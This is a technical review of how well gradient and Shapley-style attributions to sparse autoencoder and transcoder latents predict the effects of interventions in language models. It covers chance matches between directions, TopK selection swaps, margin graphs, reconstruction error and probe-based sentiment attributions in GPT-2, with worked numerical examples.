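The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The largest of N such cosines is roughly √(2 ln N) times the typical one. For 2 million directions, that factor is a little over 5, so the largest cosine is about 0.08.

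| | All 2 million latents | The 100 active latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical size of the cosine | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Largest cosine | about 0.08 | about 0.04 |
| Number beyond ±0.05 | about 2,700 | 0.14 on average |

Suppose a latent that represents the relevant concept has a cosine of 0.06 with the gradient. If we ranked latents by slope alone, about 250 others would rank above it by chance. Multiplying the slope by the activation sets the score of every inactive latent to zero, and each of those 250 has a 1 in 20,000 probability of being active. Among the active latents, the relevant one would probably have the largest cosine.

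The gradient is still correct for these chance matches. Steering with such a latent would change the output by about the predicted amount, because the latent's direction overlaps with the gradient. But this doesn't show that the concept attached to the latent is related to the output.

Šula compared the product of slope and activation with each of its factors. Scores based on slopes alone were at or below the TransMM baseline for most layers and measures, although they did better on one of his three measures. Activations alone helped a little, and the product usually did best. The algebra explains why slopes alone are such a weak signal in this setting. Summed over the whole dictionary, they equal

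g · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)

The vector in brackets is the same for every patch of every image. The sum therefore shows only how the gradient lines up with one fixed direction, regardless of which latents are active.

Multiplying by the activation doesn't remove every accidental match. A latent with an activation of 30 and a chance cosine of 0.016 gets a score of 0.48 if the gradient has length 1. The relevant latent, with an activation of 5 and a cosine of 0.06, gets 0.30. Latents that are strongly active on nearly all text can therefore rank near the top for unrelated outputs.

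### How latents share credit

Active latents can also overlap with one another. Suppose the output depends on exactly one direction, with a slope of 1. One latent points along that direction and has an activation of 3. Another represents something else, but has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction and an activation of 10. Both get a score of 3, which matches how much the output would fall if either were ablated. But the scores don't show that only the first latent represents what the output depends on.

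A larger dictionary may represent one concept with several latents. If a concept has a total attribution score of 3 and three latents with the same direction share its activation equally, each scores 1. A threshold of 1.2 excludes all three, so the circuit omits the concept. The same can happen if the three latents are active in different contexts, because each scores 3 on a third of the prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.

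Overlap can also make scores too large. One dictionary might have two active latents with opposite directions that score +8 and −5, while another reconstructs the same vector with a single latent that scores 3. The sum identity fixes the total at 3 in both cases but not how it is divided among latents, so an individual score depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

### Circuits that didn't explain the output

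Two projects tried to extend the method to other models. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The model had to infer a task from examples in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The original method did not work without changes.

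When Kharlapenko and colleagues used the log probability of the last answer as the output, latents relevant to the task often had strongly negative scores on the earlier examples. They suggest that the gradient had shrunk as it propagated back to those examples, or that the model relied mainly on copying to predict the last answer. They therefore measured the output over all examples except the first. They also gave each latent a separate node for each type of token, such as arrows or answers, instead of one node for the whole prompt. The revised circuit linked latents that detect a task to latents that carry it out. Disabling the detecting directions also disabled the executing ones, which supported this link.

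The other project was less successful. In a LessWrong post, David describes trying to explain single predictions of GPT-2 small with the algorithm of Marks and colleagues. The project scored latents using the loss, kept those with the largest scores in each part of each layer, and linked them with edges. David argues that the last latents before the output must make sense, because otherwise nothing earlier in the model can explain the output. The table shows the highest-scoring latent for each of the five prompts.

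| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top latent promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

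David counts the first and fourth as correct. This is strict, since a latent for the surnames of Michaels is clearly relevant to "Jordan". But even for the two successes, the latents from earlier parts of the model didn't help. Of the three strongest that David lists for each success, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation latent and one of the unclear latents appeared on both lists, although the prompts have nothing in common. Latents with large activations on most text could produce this pattern, as in the example with an activation of 30, but the post doesn't test this.

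David argues that ordinary SAEs each approximate the model at only one place, and that these local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation. He proposes dictionaries whose latents span several layers. Five prompts are little evidence for such a general claim. The post also doesn't compare the scores on these prompts with exact ablations, so the gradient estimates may have been accurate. Even if a graph correctly identifies which latents matter, it doesn't explain the model's behavior unless people can tell what those latents represent.

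### Attribution graphs and what they freeze

David's example of a method that works is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which researchers used to explain how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing their own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

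An MLP layer bends its input, so the slope from a latent before it to a latent after it changes with the input. A transcoder takes the MLP's place. Three things then remain between an earlier latent and the encoder score of a later one: the running sum of the residual stream, the attention layers, and normalization. The sum is linear. Attention and normalization become linear if one holds the attention weights and the normalization factor at their values for the current prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues do. The encoder score of a later latent t is then an exact sum:

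pₜ = z₁w₁ₜ + z₂w₂ₜ + … + error terms + constant

The fixed weight from latent 1 to latent t is w₁ₜ, and the edge between them is z₁w₁ₜ. If z₁ is 3 and the weight is 0.4, removing latent 1 while holding the other latents fixed lowers latent t's score by exactly 1.2. The frozen model has no curvature to cause an error, but the result applies only to that model.

Freezing the attention weights hides why a head attended to one token rather than another. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.6 and token B a weight of 0.4. Per unit of weight, token A contributes 5 to a later latent's encoder score and token B contributes 1. Of token A's 5, 2 come from the earlier latent under study. That latent also makes the head attend to A, and without it the weight on A falls to 0.1.

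| | Weight on token A | Later latent's encoder score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.6 | 3.4 | |
| Latent removed, attention frozen | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Latent removed, attention recomputed | 0.1 | 1.2 | −2.2 |

The edge of 1.2 is little more than half of the real effect. If the earlier latent influenced only the attention and contributed nothing to the value at token A, its edge would be zero, even though removing the latent would lower the later score by 2.0. This error arises because the method leaves out the softmax altogether, whereas with saturated attention the gradient includes the softmax, but the softmax is almost flat.

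The transcoder's errors get their own nodes, as in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any explanation that leads back to an error stops there.

With the error terms included and everything else unchanged, the frozen model reproduces the original output by construction, so this agreement is not evidence that the edges are right. Without the error terms, the model using Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder matched the original model's top prediction on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

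Perturbing the original model is a more informative test. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of related latents in their case studies, the later groups and the output mostly changed as the graphs predicted. Across many latents, total influence along all paths in a graph predicted ablation effects better than activations or direct edges to the output did. The frozen model's response to a perturbation resembled the original's in the layers just after the perturbed one but differed more in later layers, so short paths in a graph are better supported than long ones.

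These results don't establish David's view that the cross-layer design makes the difference, because the two projects also used different models and prompts, and only one of them replaced the MLP layers and froze the attention. Single-layer transcoders already let researchers trace edges through MLP layers, and *DifFRACT* (2026) uses them to trace circuits in an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell. It compared transcoders with SAEs at three depths, separately for the image and text streams. In all six comparisons, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output about as well as the SAEs or slightly better with the same number of active latents. In that model, at least, the simpler edges did not require a worse reconstruction.

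## Latents that switch on or off after an intervention

An edge between two latents in an attribution graph predicts a change in the later latent's encoder score, before the selection at the later layer determines which latents stay active. A gradient taken before an intervention holds this selection fixed, so it predicts no change in activation for a latent that the intervention switches on, and only a slight decrease for one that it switches off. Li measured how often the selection changes in TopK SAEs and how much error this causes.

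### A swap at the cutoff

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two latents with the highest scores, and three latents have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention at the previous layer lowers the first two scores by 0.2 and leaves the third unchanged.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Encoder score after | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Activation after | 4.8 | 0 | 2.9 |
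| True change in activation | −0.2 | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| Prediction with the old selection | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The gradient predicted all three scores correctly but the activations very poorly. Li's relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change, so a perfect prediction gives 0 and predicting no change gives 1. Here the error (0, 2.8, −2.9) has length 4.03 and the true change has length 4.18, so the relative error is 0.97.

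Integrated gradients through the selection would miss the swap too. Halfway along the path, latent 2 has fallen to 2.9 and switches off, and its gradient is zero from then on. Latent 3 has a gradient of zero before the swap because it is inactive, and afterwards because its score is constant. The method therefore gives −0.1 for latent 2 and 0 for latent 3, when the true changes are −3.0 and +2.9. Its guarantee that attributions add up to the total change doesn't apply to functions that jump.

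### The margin graph

A latent's margin is the distance its own score must move, with all other scores fixed, before its selection changes:

margin of an active latent = its score − the highest inactive score

margin of an inactive latent = its score − the lowest active score

If fewer than k scores are positive, zero takes the place of the competing score. In the example, the margins are 2.1, 0.1 and −0.1. Latent 3 became active without any change in its own score, because latent 2's score fell below it. Predicting a swap therefore requires the new scores of both latents.

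Li's margin graph uses the same gradients as the standard attribution graph. Let p be the encoder scores at the later layer before the intervention, z the activations and Δp the predicted changes in the scores. The standard graph adds Δp to z for the latents that were already active and leaves the others at zero. The margin graph adds Δp to every score and selects again:

predicted activations = TopK(p + Δp)

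In the example, this gives 4.8, 0 and 2.9, which is exactly right. Li proves that the prediction is always exact under one condition, apart from ties between scores. Let f be the transformer block between the two layers, x its input, v the change that the intervention makes to x, and J the matrix of the block's first derivatives at x. The condition is that the block responds in a straight line along the whole intervention:

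f(x + tv) = f(x) + tJv for every t from 0 to 1

Encoder scores are a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so if the predicted activation is exact, the scores are too, and applying TopK to them gives exact latent activations. Any error left in the margin graph must therefore come from curvature in the block.

Under the same condition, if newly active latents account for a fraction p of the squared change, the standard graph's relative error is at least √p. In the example, latent 3 accounts for 2.9² out of 17.45, or 48%, so the error is at least 0.69. The actual error is higher because the standard graph also misses most of latent 2's drop.

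### How much of the error comes from the old selection

Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs, each pair at two neighbouring layers. Four pairs belong to versions of Pythia-70M and one to Pythia-160M. A sixth public pair uses ReLU. At one token in each of 512 held-out sequences, Li scaled every active latent at the earlier layer to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 times its activation. Li then reran the next block to get the exact effect on the later layer's latents at that token.

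Zeroing one latent changed the later selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Reducing it by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25%. When a zero ablation changed the selection, the latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. The table gives the median relative error for four of the pairs.

| SAE pair | Standard, latent zeroed | Margin, latent zeroed | Standard, latent × 0.9 | Margin, latent × 0.9 |
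| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 (main pair) | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph works well when the intervention is small, because the same latents usually stay selected. With larger interventions, its gradients are still reasonably accurate. Li set a size limit for interventions using other data. For the 852 of 1,024 zero ablations on the main pair that fell below this limit, the predicted changes in the encoder scores had a median error of 6.4%.

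Two comparisons support the conclusion that the old selection causes most of the error. The first added a repair for saturated attention, similar to the QK fix. The median error on the main pair, over all three scaling factors, fell only from 0.564 to 0.552 with the old selection, but to 0.024 with a new one. The second updated every latent's score but kept the cutoff from before the intervention. The error was still 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. In the three-latent example, the old cutoff of 3.0 would correctly switch off latent 2 but fail to switch on latent 3.

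The errors would look smaller if only the strongest latents mattered. On the public TopK pairs, the cutoff was 6% to 15% of the highest score at the same token, so the latents that enter or leave the active set are among the weakest active ones. The standard graph can describe the strong latents well and still miss most of the change, because most of it comes from weak latents jumping to or from zero.

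ReLU latents switch on and off without a jump. On the ReLU pair, 69% of zero ablations moved some latent across zero, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. This fits the algebra, but it is not a clean comparison of selection rules because the ReLU and TopK SAEs for the same model also differ in their training.

JumpReLU latents also switch on or off abruptly, but each one depends only on its own score. Latent 3 in the example would not change under JumpReLU, because its score did not move. Li defines a margin for this rule but did not measure any JumpReLU SAEs. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, so the size of the problem in their attribution graphs is unknown.

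### Where the margin graph stops helping

On the main pair, 82% of the latents that the margin graph predicted would switch on did so, and the graph predicted 83% of those that switched on. The calculation needs both the margin and the predicted increase. Given the correct number of newly active latents, a ranking by margin alone identified 43% of them. A ranking by predicted increase alone identified fewer than 3%, because the latents with the largest predicted increases almost never reached the cutoff.

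Li also gives a test for which predictions are safe. A latent's predicted state must be correct if its predicted margin is larger than the possible error in its own score plus the largest possible error among its competitors. These possible errors depend on how fast the block's derivatives change, which Li estimated from three points along each intervention. The test accepted 59% to 87% of the predicted states for single latents, and all the accepted predictions were correct. But it accepted only 32% to 57% of the latents predicted to be active, and the estimates could miss a sharper bend between the three points.

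Removing several latents at once makes a larger change, so the block's curvature matters more. On the main pair, zeroing two latents gave the margin graph a median error of 0.347, and zeroing all 16 active latents gave it 0.670. The standard graph did slightly better for all 16, at 0.631. Averaging the block's derivatives at five points along the intervention and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.124.

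None of these estimates saves time on a fast graphics card. For the 48 interventions at one token on an NVIDIA A100, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and exact recomputation took 2.9. Exact recomputation is quick because it reruns only one block of a small model, and it remained faster up to 768 interventions, the largest number Li timed. On an Apple M4, the margin graph first became faster at 192 interventions. Li therefore recommends exact recomputation to anyone who needs only the new activations. The timings don't cover larger models or effects on more distant layers.

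### Better latent predictions, worse output predictions

Li next tested whether better predictions of latents also give better predictions of the model's output. Each prompt paired a singular subject with a plural noun, or the reverse, as in "The author near the cabinets". Li measured the output as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each graph, Li multiplied the predicted change in the later latents by their decoder directions, added the result to the original activation at the last token, and ran the rest of the model from there.

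The test covered 4,893 interventions on the main pair, after Li excluded those with very small true effects. The table gives the mean error of the predicted change in the logit difference.

| Latent activations used in the patch | Mean error |
| --- | --- |
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random extra latents at the cutoff | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new activations | 0.269 |
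| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Before seeing the results, Li had required the margin graph's error to be less than 80% of the standard graph's, but it was almost twice the standard graph's. The error is large mainly because the patch updates the latents but keeps the old reconstruction error. Inaccurate latents can't be the main reason, since even the exact activations did worse than predicting no change.

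The three-latent example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the decoder directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are at right angles to each other, and each latent's encoder score is the activation's component along that latent's direction.

| | Full activation | Part from the latents | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 5.0d₁ + 3.0d₂ + 2.9d₃ | 5.0d₁ + 3.0d₂ | 2.9d₃ |
| True state after | 4.8d₁ + 2.8d₂ + 2.9d₃ | 4.8d₁ + 2.9d₃ | 2.8d₂ |
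| Standard graph's patch | 4.8d₁ + 2.8d₂ + 2.9d₃ | 4.8d₁ + 2.8d₂ | 2.9d₃ |
| Margin graph's patch | 4.8d₁ + 5.8d₃ | 4.8d₁ + 2.9d₃ | 2.9d₃ |

The activation contained 2.9 of d₃ both before and after the intervention, first as part of the reconstruction error and then as part of latent 3. The margin graph predicts the new latents correctly, but its patch counts d₃ twice and removes d₂ entirely. The standard graph predicts both latents incorrectly, but its patch gives the right activation. If the output depends only on d₂, with a slope of 1, the true effect is −0.2. The standard graph's patch gives this value, while the margin graph's gives −3.0.

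Real activations showed a milder form of the same pattern. On the public TopK pairs, when the selection changed, the part decoded from the latents that switched on or off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the model's activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. The corresponding ratio on the ReLU pair was 0.045.

The result therefore points more to a problem with holding the error fixed than to a defect in the margin graph. In Li's check on other prompts, a patch with the exact latents and the exact new error reproduced the intervention's effect. If both graphs also updated the error to match their shared prediction of the activation, their patches would be identical, and the choice of selection would not affect the output. The test covered only one SAE pair, one task and interventions at the last token. Li had planned a second task,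 continuing a repeated sequence of words, but the model preferred the right answer on only 44% of the development prompts, below the 70% that Li required.

A fixed error also makes predictions less accurate when they pass through several layers. Li predicted the latents two layers after an intervention by decoding the change in the middle layer's latents and passing it through the next block. Over all three scaling factors, the median relative error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. It was still 0.996 with the exact middle latents. When Li instead passed the predicted change in the activation itself through both blocks and selected latents only at the end, the median relative error was 0.053. This method estimates the total effect well but does not show which middle latents carry it, which is usually what researchers build a graph to find out.

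### Edges between latents and attributions to the output

The attribution of a latent to the output, z(g · d), doesn't pass through a second encoder. The attributions that Guo and colleagues study and the node scores of Marks and colleagues are both of this kind. Curvature can still make such a score wrong, but a swap among later latents can't affect it, because the model computes its output from the whole activation, regardless of how a later SAE would divide it.

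Edges between latents are different because they end at an encoder. Ameisen and colleagues say that a latent's activity is the sum of its incoming edges only "up to its activation threshold", so an edge can predict a score correctly even if the latent switches off. Their graphs include only latents that are active on the original prompt, so there is no node for a latent that would switch on in place of one that switched off.

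Their frozen model also holds the reconstruction errors fixed, but its latents can still cross their thresholds. If a perturbation switches on a latent, the model could therefore include part of the activation twice, as in Li's patches. Nobody has tested whether such jumps contribute to the mismatches between their graphs and perturbations of the original model.

The choice of measurement can hide selection errors or exaggerate their importance. *DifFRACT* checks its graphs by ablating one latent in the original image generator and recording the change in a later latent's encoder score. This tests the gradient fairly, but it doesn't show whether the later latent stayed active. Counting changes in activations can instead make selection errors seem more important than they are. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, counts the breadth and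 size of changes in other latents among the side effects of steering. In a TopK SAE, swaps at the cutoff would add to such a measure even when the model's activation had hardly changed.

### Graphs from different training runs

The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs trained from different random weights. Li trained six such pairs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each SAE with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active per token. The latents often had no exact counterparts. At layer 3, only 20% of decoder directions closely matched a single direction from another run.

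Li therefore rewrote each decoder direction from one run as a weighted sum of up to 32 directions from another, and did the same with the encoder weights. These sums can convert one run's graph into an estimate of the other's. The estimate scores 1 if it reproduces every edge, and an empty graph scores 0. For the edges between the first run's active latents, the score was 0.85 when the conversion could use every latent in the second run, but 0.47 when it could use only those that were active there.

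Suppose a latent's direction in run A equals 0.8b₁ + 0.6b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the directions of two latents in run B. If both of those latents have a weight of 1 to the same later latent, the weight for run A's latent is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. If b₂'s latent is just below the cutoff, run B's graph leaves it out, and the converted weight is only 0.8, about 43% lower, even though the model's computation is the same.

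Li restored some of the inactive latents to find which ones accounted for the missing part. Restoring the tenth closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. This supports the cutoff as the main explanation. However, a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,600, or 50 times the number of active ones, so many of them can't have been close to being selected. Adding that many latents to a graph would also make it much less sparse, and therefore harder to read.

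The loss was almost as large, 0.34 compared with 0.38, for two runs that started from the same weights but used the training data in a different order. The result was better for latents with a close counterpart, which was active at the same token in 84% of cases. When two runs give different graphs, a researcher can therefore check the scores of the missing latents before concluding that the circuits differ.

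## Attribution methods that agree with each other but not with interventions

Several attribution methods can rank latents in a similar order and all fail to predict the effects of interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed found this in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, when they tested SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input on SAE latents.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP values. To compute them, one switches the inputs from baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's SHAP value is the average change in output from switching it, over all possible orders of switching.

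### Two probes and a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, which are small classifiers, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. They ran each sentence through GPT-2, took the activation vector after layer 7 at the last token, and encoded it with an SAE that has 32,768 latents. The probes predicted sentiment from the latents' activations. The linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the latents, classified 76.1% of validation sentences correctly. The nonlinear probe, which has 32 hidden ReLU units, reached 73.5%. It used only 116 latents, which had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active on at least 5% of sentences.

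The attributions explain a probe's output. All three methods used the same 100 training sentences as a background, from which each latent gets an average activation μ. For the linear probe, with weight w and activation z, each method gives

attribution = w(z − μ)

Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed scores over 2,000 held-out sentences, so each latent has one overall score per method.

Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 by either setting a latent to zero or steering with it, using a larger step for latents with larger typical activations. They measured the output as GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful" at the end of the sentence. They then computed two rank correlations between the attributions and the effects, one using their sizes and one using their signed values.

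### Weak correlations with the measured effects

For the nonlinear probe, the methods agreed fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input. The table shows how well the attribution scores matched the effects of steering at the last token. The numbers in brackets are p-values corrected for multiple tests, and asterisks mark those below 0.05.

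| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input | 0.256 (0.011)* | −0.054 (0.563) |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 (0.487) | 0.410 (<0.0001)* |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.279 (0.009)* | −0.157 (0.162) |
| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | 0.278 (0.009)* | −0.046 (0.862) |
| Nonlinear | Gradient × input | 0.197 (0.080) | −0.031 (0.862) |
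| Nonlinear | Probe weight (unsigned) | −0.011 (0.911) | not applicable |

The paper reports that four of eight tests survived for the linear probe, but three of those four are the same score under different names, so the count in its discussion, two of four, is better. For the nonlinear probe, two of seven survived. Even the strongest correlation with size was only 0.279, which means the two rankings share about 8% of their variance.

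Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 latents, and no correlation was significant after correction. They take this as a sign that the associations depend on which latents are drawn. Low statistical power is a simpler explanation. With 20 latents, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to pass even an uncorrected test, so most draws would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.26. For effect size with the linear probe, the correlation averaged 0.264 over the ten draws, close to the 0.241 for all 116 latents when steering covered every token. The associations are weak, but these draws give no reason to think they are absent.

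### What agreement between methods can show

Researchers have often used agreement with an established attribution method as evidence for a new one. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) examined this practice for attributions to input words rather than latents. On the same film-review dataset, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and Deep SHAP was 0.81 for a recurrent network and 0.04 for a transformer. The low correlation doesn't prove that either method is poor on the transformer because, as Neely and colleagues point out, several rankings may be equally faithful. Without a known correct ranking, the correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

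Two attribution methods can also correlate strongly with each other while both correlate weakly with the effects of interventions. In the nonlinear probe, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.80 with gradient times input and 0.28 with the size of the steering effects. Those two values are mathematically consistent with any correlation from −0.35 to 0.80 between gradient times input and the size of the effects. The measured correlation was 0.20.

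The three methods also use the same probe and compare a latent's activation with the same background, so a latent whose activation is far from its background average tends to get a large score from all of them. The unsigned probe weight, which leaves out the activation, had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from the shared activations and background, although Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test that. One could test it by replacing the probe's weights with random numbers and measuring how much agreement remains.

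### Averages that cancel

For the linear probe, the failure to predict direction has a simple explanation. The weight w is constant, so averaging the attribution over sentences gives

average attribution = w × (average activation on the held-out sentences − μ)

The held-out sentences and the background are both random samples from the same dataset, so their average activations should differ only by chance, and the difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose a latent has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 2.0 on the held-out sentences. If the background average is 2.3, the score is −0.15. If another 100 sentences give a background average of 1.7, the score for the same latent and probe is +0.15.

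The probe weight w doesn't have this problem. It is also the natural prediction for steering, because adding α to a latent changes the linear probe's output by αw, regardless of the latent's activation. This may be why the weight predicted the direction of the effects (0.410) and the averaged attribution did not (−0.054).

The size of the averaged score may still carry information. Chance differences tend to be larger for latents whose activations vary more, and latents with large activations also received larger steering steps. Part of the 0.256 correlation could come from this shared dependence on scale. Xie and Al-Moubayed tried equal steps on only 20 latents, too few to settle the question.

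They also compared the averaged scores with attributions for single sentences, this time using ablation. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 latents with the largest scores on that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged scores. Many latents with large averaged scores are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive latent has no effect. They therefore repeated the comparison with active latents only.

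| Probe and latents | Size, per sentence | Size, averaged | Direction, per sentence | Direction, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, all | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear, all | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Nonlinear, active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

With all latents included, the per-sentence scores ranked the sizes of effects better in every sentence. Among active latents, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the nonlinear one. So the per-sentence scores had done well largely because they identified which latents were active.

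The advantage in direction remained, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information. The formula supports this. An active latent is usually above its average, so its per-sentence score usually has the sign of its weight, while the sign of the averaged score is mostly chance. But the per-sentence correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are weak, and most of the gap comes from the strongly negative correlations for the averages. Each probe has one set of averaged scores for all 100 sentences, and both probes used the same background, so the very small p-values show that these particular averages did badly across many sentences. Another background might give a correlation near zero, at least for the linear probe. In the nonlinear probe, the slopes vary between sentences, so the averages don't cancel completely.

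### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Nobody knows which latents should matter in ordinary sentences, so Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences that differ in a known way. In the deletion pairs, they removed the only sentiment word from a sentence. In the insertion pairs, they added a clause of the form "it was [word]." to a sentence that had no sentiment word. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

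They then tested whether the attribution scores distinguished the latents whose activations had changed from distractors. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a changed latent scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so 0.5 is chance. They also ablated latents in the edited sentence and correlated the effects with the attribution scores.

| Edit | Score | AUROC | Correlation with ablation effects |
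| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | SHAP, per sentence | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Deletion | All three methods, averaged | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Deletion | Probe weight | 0.503 | −0.099 |
| Insertion | SHAP, per sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Insertion | All three methods, averaged | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| Insertion | Probe weight | 0.610 | 0.167 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many latents, each of which changes too little to detect. They conclude that attribution finds the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

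The insertion result is less impressive than it looks. The averaged score reached 0.792 even though it is the same for every sentence, so it can't have located the sentiment in a particular one. Every insertion adds nearly the same clause and ends with a full stop, and the SAE reads the last token. The same latents therefore probably change in most pairs, and a fixed list can contain them. Testing pairs with a neutral ending, such as "it was Tuesday.", would show how much of the 0.792 depends on sentiment.

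A deletion may leave the last token unchanged. If "a brilliant little film" becomes "a little film", the SAE still reads the token "film", and only the context that GPT-2 has carried over to that token differs. The activations of the 20 latents with the largest averaged scores also correlated only weakly with the presence of a sentiment word, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.063 across the held-out reviews.

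Another possible cause is that the attributions and ablations used the edited sentence. Suppose "brilliant" activates a latent at 4, the latent's weight is 0.5 and its background average is 0.2. Before "brilliant" is deleted, the latent's attribution is 0.5 × (4 − 0.2) = 1.9. Afterwards the latent is inactive, so its attribution is 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1 and ablating it has no effect. A score computed on the shorter sentence is therefore unlikely to identify a latent that only the longer sentence activates. Scoring both sentences in each pair would separate this problem from any real difference between insertions and deletions.

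### The function explained and the function tested

Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2 rather than in the probe because, they reason, an attribution for a latent is supposed to be about the language model. But the attributions they tested describe the probe, which GPT-2 doesn't use to compute anything.

For the linear probe, the three methods give the same scores, and Xie and Al-Moubayed's numerical check found differences of less than a millionth. The scores are also exact, because replacing z with μ changes the probe's output by w(z − μ). The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists linear models among the cases where SHAP has a closed form. It also describes a variant that accounts for correlations between inputs and can give different scores, but those would also describe the probe. Because the probe's slope is constant, saturation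 and curvature can't cause errors, so the mismatch with GPT-2 can't come from a gradient approximation.

The disagreement with interventions can arise because the probe uses different information from GPT-2. The probe was trained to predict human sentiment labels, not GPT-2's preference for "wonderful". It can also give weight to a latent that merely accompanies the one that matters. Guo and colleagues give an example with two activations that always have the same value, where the model's output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first has a slope of 1, although changing the first alone has no effect on the output. The L1 penalty that Xie and Al-Moubayed used on their linear probe makes this error more likely, because it favours few nonzero weights regardless of which of two matching latents GPT-2 uses.

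The attributions also disagree with the ablations because they measure a latent relative to its average, while the ablations set it to zero. If a latent has a probe weight of 0.5, an average of 2 and a current value of 3, its attribution is 0.5, but zeroing it would lower even the probe's own output by 1.5.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) treat faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model, but evaluations observe the model only through a numerical score, such as a logit. One criterion they analyse, infidelity, is

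infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

x is the input, I is the change subtracted from it, s is the chosen score, and φ lists the predicted change in s per unit of each input. If s is the linear probe and φ is its weights, infidelity is zero for every I. Suppose a latent has a weight of 0.5 and we lower its activation by 2. The predicted fall is 1.0, which matches the fall in the probe's output. If GPT-2's logit difference instead rises by 0.2, the same attribution has a squared error of 0 for the probe and 1.44 for GPT-2.

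The experiment shows that averaged attributions through a sentiment probe are a poor way to choose latents for steering GPT-2, at least for this SAE and task. Gradients of GPT-2's own output might not do as badly.

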